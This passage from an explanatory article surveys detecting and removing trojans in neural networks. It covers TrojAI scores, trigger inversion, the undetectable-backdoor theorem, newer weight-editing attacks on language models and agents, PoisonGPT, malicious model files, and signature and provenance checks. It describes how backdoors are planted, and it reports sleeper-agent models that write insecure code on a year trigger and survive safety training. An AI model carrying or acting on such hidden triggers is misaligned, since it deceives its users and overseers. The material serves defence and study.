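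The main measure was ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. These are some of the results that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion and related methods:

| Round | Purdue | SRI International | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
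| Sentence attitude, April 2021 | 0.94 | – | 0.79 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | – | 0.84 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | – | 0.71 | – |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The report calls trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as models grew. The main alternative was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's stored numbers without running the model. It is much faster and worked well on small models when the team had similar models for comparison. In large networks, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out.

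Much of the progress in inversion came from making it faster. Neural Cleanse searches every label in turn. Purdue's K-Arm works briefly on one label, then chooses the next based on how small each label's pattern is and how fast it is shrinking. Some randomness in the choice lets K-Arm return to labels whose patterns shrink slowly at first. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, and slightly improved accuracy.

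Gradient descent can adjust a pixel's brightness slightly but cannot adjust a word that way, so text needed a different method. PICCOLO, also from Purdue, replaces the unknown trigger word with a probability for each word in the vocabulary, and gradient descent can adjust these probabilities smoothly. It seldom recovers the exact trigger, so it checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the most likely words. On 3,839 language models from three rounds, 1,932 of which contained backdoors, its ROC-AUC was about 0.9.

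These scores probably overstate the detectors' ability somewhat, because each round came with practice models of the same kind and the teams tuned their software to them. Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily overfitted to a round's characteristics and that a method for images often needed substantial work before it could handle text. Someone who downloads a single model may have no similar models for tuning a detector.

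### Backdoors that nobody planted

A detector that searches for small, powerful patterns will also find them in some clean networks. When Liu and colleagues ran ABS on clean models trained to recognise animals and vehicles, it found patterns in a few of them that caused up to 80% of images to be classified as deer. The patterns resembled antlers. Most deer in the training photographs had antlers, so the networks had learned to treat antlers as nearly enough to identify a deer.

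The TrojAI report calls such shortcuts natural trojans. They cause false alarms because the test measures a pattern's effect on the output, which can be the same whether the weakness came from an attacker or from the training data. An attacker could exploit either kind. The same ambiguity arose when researchers ran ABS on 30 public models of unknown history. In one model, which estimated age, a small pattern moved 88.1% of test photographs into the 25–32 group, and the researchers could say only that the model was suspicious "or at least faulty".

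Purdue's Ex-Ray is designed to tell planted triggers from strong natural features, using a method Liu also describes in his dissertation. It finds the inner neurons that normally distinguish one class from another, such as deer from horses, and then the neurons the suspected trigger works through. If the two sets mostly overlap, the trigger is probably a natural feature. Adding this check improved the accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%, but false alarms remained a problem throughout TrojAI.

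### Removal and large language models

TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack's success that it eliminated by the share of clean accuracy that it preserved. On image classifiers, pruning weights scored 0.52. The best method in the report's comparison, from SRI, used 300 clean reference images to correct the network's internal activity and scored 0.97 (0.94 in the report's text). After that repair, 7% of triggered images still produced the attacker's answer.

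The deeper difficulty is that a defender who has removed one trigger cannot tell whether others remain, so Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as unsolved. Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers for one label in a traffic-sign network, and one round of detection and repair dealt with only one. Three rounds brought the success rate of all nine below 5%, but the researchers knew there were nine.

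They say the same of large language models, despite the perfect scores in the 2024 round. Purdue's winning detector, BAIT, looks for the sentence that the attacker wants the model to produce, not for the trigger. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After training on a fixed target sentence, it tends to complete that sentence when BAIT adds the first token to ordinary prompts. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible beginning and flags the model if one leads to an unusually predictable sentence. In a wider test on 125 models, its average ROC-AUC was 0.98.

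This depends on the target being a particular piece of text. An attacker may instead want a general behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which can take countless forms. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when the prompt indicated a certain year, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A trigger can also be an idea or the course of a conversation, and no search can cover all the ways of expressing those. According to the TrojAI report, which is current to January 2026, the programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems have.

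### What theory rules out

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that there are backdoors no efficient test can detect. An efficient test is one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The scope of the proofs depends on what the tester can examine.

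If the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, the result applies to any classifier. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a string that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker can then change an input slightly so that it carries a valid signature, and the model gives the answer the attacker chose. If secure signatures exist, no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the altered model and the original give different answers. The guarantee does not cover a tester who opens the file and finds the signature check.

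"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) proves that a backdoor can be undetectable to testers who have all the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws those numbers from a subtly altered distribution. Telling this distribution from the honest one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

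The 2018 attack meets neither set of conditions. The attacker starts from weights someone else has trained, makes one neuron unusually influential and leaves a shortcut that gradient descent can find. The theorem proves only that undetectable backdoors exist, so it is consistent with the success of Neural Cleanse and ABS. TrojanNet falls in between. Gradient descent is little help in finding its trigger, a four-by-four patch of black and white pixels, but a computer can try all 65,536 possible patterns at a given position, whereas it could not feasibly try every possible signature.

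The theorem rules out a general-purpose detector that could certify any network as clean. Reese and colleagues cite it when explaining why TrojAI turned to mitigation in its later years. Mitigation measures, such as adding noise to every input, may disable a trigger even if nobody has found it.

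## What is known about tampered models in circulation

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case, outside research, of the attack described in the 2018 paper, in which someone downloads a published network, plants a trojan in it and republishes it. The attack has become much easier since then, and people have used public model repositories to spread a different threat, model files containing malicious code.

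### Later attacks without the original data

The 2018 attack needs replacement examples and retraining, which took several days for the face network. In *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020) adapted this approach for cases where the user retrains the downloaded model for a new task or removes its less important neurons. They tested the attack on face photographs, brain scans and heart recordings. On images, they report that attack success rose by 27.9% to 100% when a defender took such steps. The attacker still needs some relevant public data.

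The 2024 data-free attack by Wang and colleagues at Shandong University (a different Wang) also works without a trigger. In their example, the attacker retrains a downloaded face-recognition network on photographs of Alice, who is not a registered user, until it identifies her as Candy, who is. Alice can then get through an access-control system with nothing added to her face, so there is no small added pattern for a detector to find. This backdoor works only for the people or things the attacker chose in advance, whereas the 2018 trigger can disguise anyone who carries it.

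*DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes an attack on vision transformers, a newer type of image network. The attacker rewrites the published weights directly, without retraining or any real, substitute or synthetic data, which takes milliseconds. Unlike TrojanNet, the attack leaves the network's structure unchanged.

Language models can now make such edits. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra altered several networks, including one that reads handwritten digits, without using any task data or running the network it was editing. Every trigger in the test sets then worked. In one pretrained model, clean accuracy rose from 72.7% to 73.4%. The results cover only the edited models that GPT-6 Astra returned, so they don't show how likely a new request is to succeed.

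In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, a different Purdue group working with Stony Brook University, had AI agents plant backdoors in five open-weight models that handle images and text. The attack required no training, used 100 sample images per task and cost under $30 per model. An auditing agent that could read only the weights flagged every altered model and no clean ones, but it examined few models, and all the backdoors came from the same method.

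An AI agent can run commands and change files, so a backdoor in one can do more than produce a wrong label. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes Lazarus, a demonstration in which researchers edited fewer than ten neurons to make an agent carry out an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

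The other study, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), is about coding agents. Microsoft presents it as research into how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead an agent to run malicious code. Microsoft's summary does not report an attack on any real organisation.

### What searches of public models have found

TrojAI's researchers also ran their detectors on models from public repositories. Reese and colleagues report that by January 2026 this work had found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems, and that hidden triggers were not being seen in the wild. Most publicly known cases were academic demonstrations or fairly simple poisoning attempts.

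One demonstration, PoisonGPT, came close to the 2018 scenario. In 2023 researchers altered an open language model to give a false answer to a particular question, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models, under a misspelt version of the original publisher's name. They did this to show that someone could put a tampered model where users might download it by mistake. Unlike the 2018 attack, the altered model had no separate trigger.

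Reese and colleagues warn that the lack of known attacks does not guarantee safety. Their finding is also narrow, since it would not cover a tampered model that a few hundred people had downloaded, which is neither a coordinated attack nor a widely deployed system. They do not say alongside the finding how many models they scanned.

The number matters a good deal. Suppose researchers scan 1,000 models picked at random, using a detector that catches 90% of trojaned ones, and find none. The usual 95% upper limit on the share of trojaned models is then about

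3 / (1,000 × 0.9)

or one in 300. In a repository of a million models, that still leaves room for more than 3,000 trojaned ones. The calculation also assumes that the detector works as well on unfamiliar models as on test models, which is doubtful given how closely the TrojAI teams tuned their software to each round.

Even a successful detection can be hard to pick out from false alarms. If one model in 1,000 is trojaned and the same detector wrongly flags 10% of clean models, a scan of 10,000 models produces about 1,008 alarms, of which nine are real. Somebody then has to work out which nine, and natural trojans make that harder.

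Victims may not notice a backdoor. It can stay unused for years, and when an attacker uses it, the result may look like an ordinary mistake. If a face-recognition lock lets in the wrong person once, its owner will probably blame the lock's accuracy.

Attackers have had opportunities to tamper with models. Reese and colleagues report that the security company Wiz found weaknesses in Hugging Face's platform that gave Wiz's researchers unauthorised access to public and private models. An attacker could have used that access to modify the models. Reese and colleagues also cite a news report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had allegedly sabotaged the training of a model. Neither incident involved a known backdoor.

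The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that crude backdoors are uncommon in popular models, since the growing number of researchers looking for them would probably have found one. It is much weaker evidence that no careful attacker has planted a backdoor for a single target, because such an attacker has good reason to use it rarely.

### Malicious code in model files

Attackers can also hide malicious code in a model file, which is simpler than editing the model's weights. Many models come in pickle, a Python format for saving data. A pickle file can include instructions that run as soon as someone loads it, so opening the model can give an attacker control of the computer before the model processes any input.

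*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) examined Hugging Face models with a tool that recorded what each file did to the computer. The tool flagged 86 files, and the researchers judged 14 of them deliberately malicious. Nine of these connected to an outside machine. Others did little harm. One listed the files in a folder, and another printed "pwnd!", hacker slang for having taken over a system. A comment in the code of two files suggested to the researchers that whoever wrote them was mostly trying out the method.

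These files are evidence that people will upload malicious models, but not that anyone has planted backdoors in weights. Malicious code and poisoned weights need different defences. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanning as the first line of defence against malicious code. It treats poisoned weights as a subtler problem, because the model has learned its bad behaviour and runs no malicious program. Safer file formats such as safetensors also protect against malicious code, because they store the weights without any code that could run on loading.

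File scanners and safe formats would not stop a model trojaned by the 2018 method, since it differs from the original only in the values of its weights. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) makes this point and also claims that neither defence could ever inspect a model's behaviour, because a hidden rule looks like any other ability until its trigger appears. That is a fair description of file scanners, but it would be too strong as a claim about weights in general, because trigger inversion has found many planted backdoors without knowing the trigger.

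### What signatures and other checks establish

A checksum is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight in a model changes its checksum, so users can recalculate it and compare it with the one the publisher lists. But an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the listed checksum. Users can detect this if the publisher creates a digital signature by signing the checksum with a secret key. Anyone can then verify the signature with the matching public key, obtained from somewhere else.

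Signatures protect against only some of the ways an attacker can distribute a tampered model. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists three ways to get an altered file to users: a malicious maintainer, a compromised publishing account, and interception between a download site and the user. A signature exposes a file altered by interception. It also exposes one uploaded through a compromised account, provided the hijacker cannot reach the publisher's signing key. It does not help against a malicious maintainer, who can sign the trojaned model.

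In the 2018 paper's self-driving example, a user who checked the company's signature would detect the tampering if the attacker passed off the altered network as the company's own. If the attacker instead published it under another name, as an improved version, the attacker's own signature on it would be valid, and checking it would not reveal the tampering.

Other checks cover some of the remaining gaps:

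| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of a certain key approved this exact file | Whether the model was clean when they signed it |
| Provenance record | Which base model, data and changes the publisher declares | Whether the record is true and complete |
| Malware scan | The file contains no malicious code that the scanner recognises | Behaviour stored in the weights |
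| Comparison with the original | Which weights have changed | What the changes do, and whether the original was clean |
| Backdoor detection | Whether a search turns up a trigger of the kind it looks for | Other kinds of trigger |
| Monitoring in use | How the model has behaved so far | How it will behave when a trigger first appears |

According to Pogorelec, Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Ordinary retraining changes weights broadly, whereas the neurons implanted by Lazarus appear as large changes in a few places. AI agents can spot such edits when asked to look, but Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos cautions that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

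That rule of thumb would work less well on the 2018 attack. Liu and colleagues' attacker retrains all the layers after the chosen neuron, so the changes would probably be spread across those layers, much as they are when an honest user adapts a model. The comparison would still expose a trojaned file offered as an exact copy of the original, because any difference would be suspicious. If the file is offered as an adapted version, differences are expected, and the user has to judge what effect they have.

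Users can also limit the damage a backdoor could cause, even if they never find it. For agents, Microsoft recommends granting only the permissions a task needs, running generated code in isolation, restricting outgoing network traffic and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. Restricting permissions would not protect a face-recognition lock, because the harmful result is the name the model outputs, but the lock's owner could require a badge as well as a face.

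### Official guidance

US agencies give similar advice. In *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to verify the integrity and provenance of any model they acquire, and to scan and test it before use. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the National Security Agency and partner agencies in five countries recommend checksums and signatures, and tell organisations to inspect imported models in a secure area before running them on their main systems.

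Reese and colleagues add that organisations need a dedicated team or a certification body to test models by attacking them before they go into critical systems. They consider no single safeguard sufficient, and recommend combining provenance checks, careful data sourcing, runtime filtering and continuous monitoring.

An organisation can follow most of this advice with tools it already has for other software. Testing is the exception, because ordinary test sets contain no triggers, and none of these documents describes a test that would certify a model as free of backdoors.

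### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In the United States, the political argument has mainly been about where models come from. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) on a study by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The chairs found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The models are cheap, capable and easy to customise.

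The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative. Neither a model's country of origin nor its popularity with American companies is evidence of a backdoor, though a government can reasonably worry about depending on suppliers in a rival state even without proof that any of them has done wrong.

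The chairs' concern also involves a different attacker from the one in the 2018 paper. A Chinese developer would control the training from the start, like the attacker in *BadNets*. A valid signature would only confirm that the model came from the developer the chairs distrust, and comparing the file with the original would not help because the developer's version is the original. But barring Chinese models would not stop someone from altering an American open model and republishing it.

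Open models have security advantages. A company can run one on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send its data to the developer, and it can keep using a version it has already examined. Outside researchers can also examine the weights, which most of the detection methods in TrojAI required. Reese and colleagues say the release of Meta's LLaMA models in February 2023 allowed the programme to begin work on large language models.

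Customers of a closed model can usually only submit inputs and read the answers, and the undetectability theorem applies to any classifier tested this way. They therefore have to trust the company's security, including its defences against insiders. Publishing a model's weights has the disadvantage of letting attackers edit them, as the 2018 attack requires, and the developer cannot take them back.
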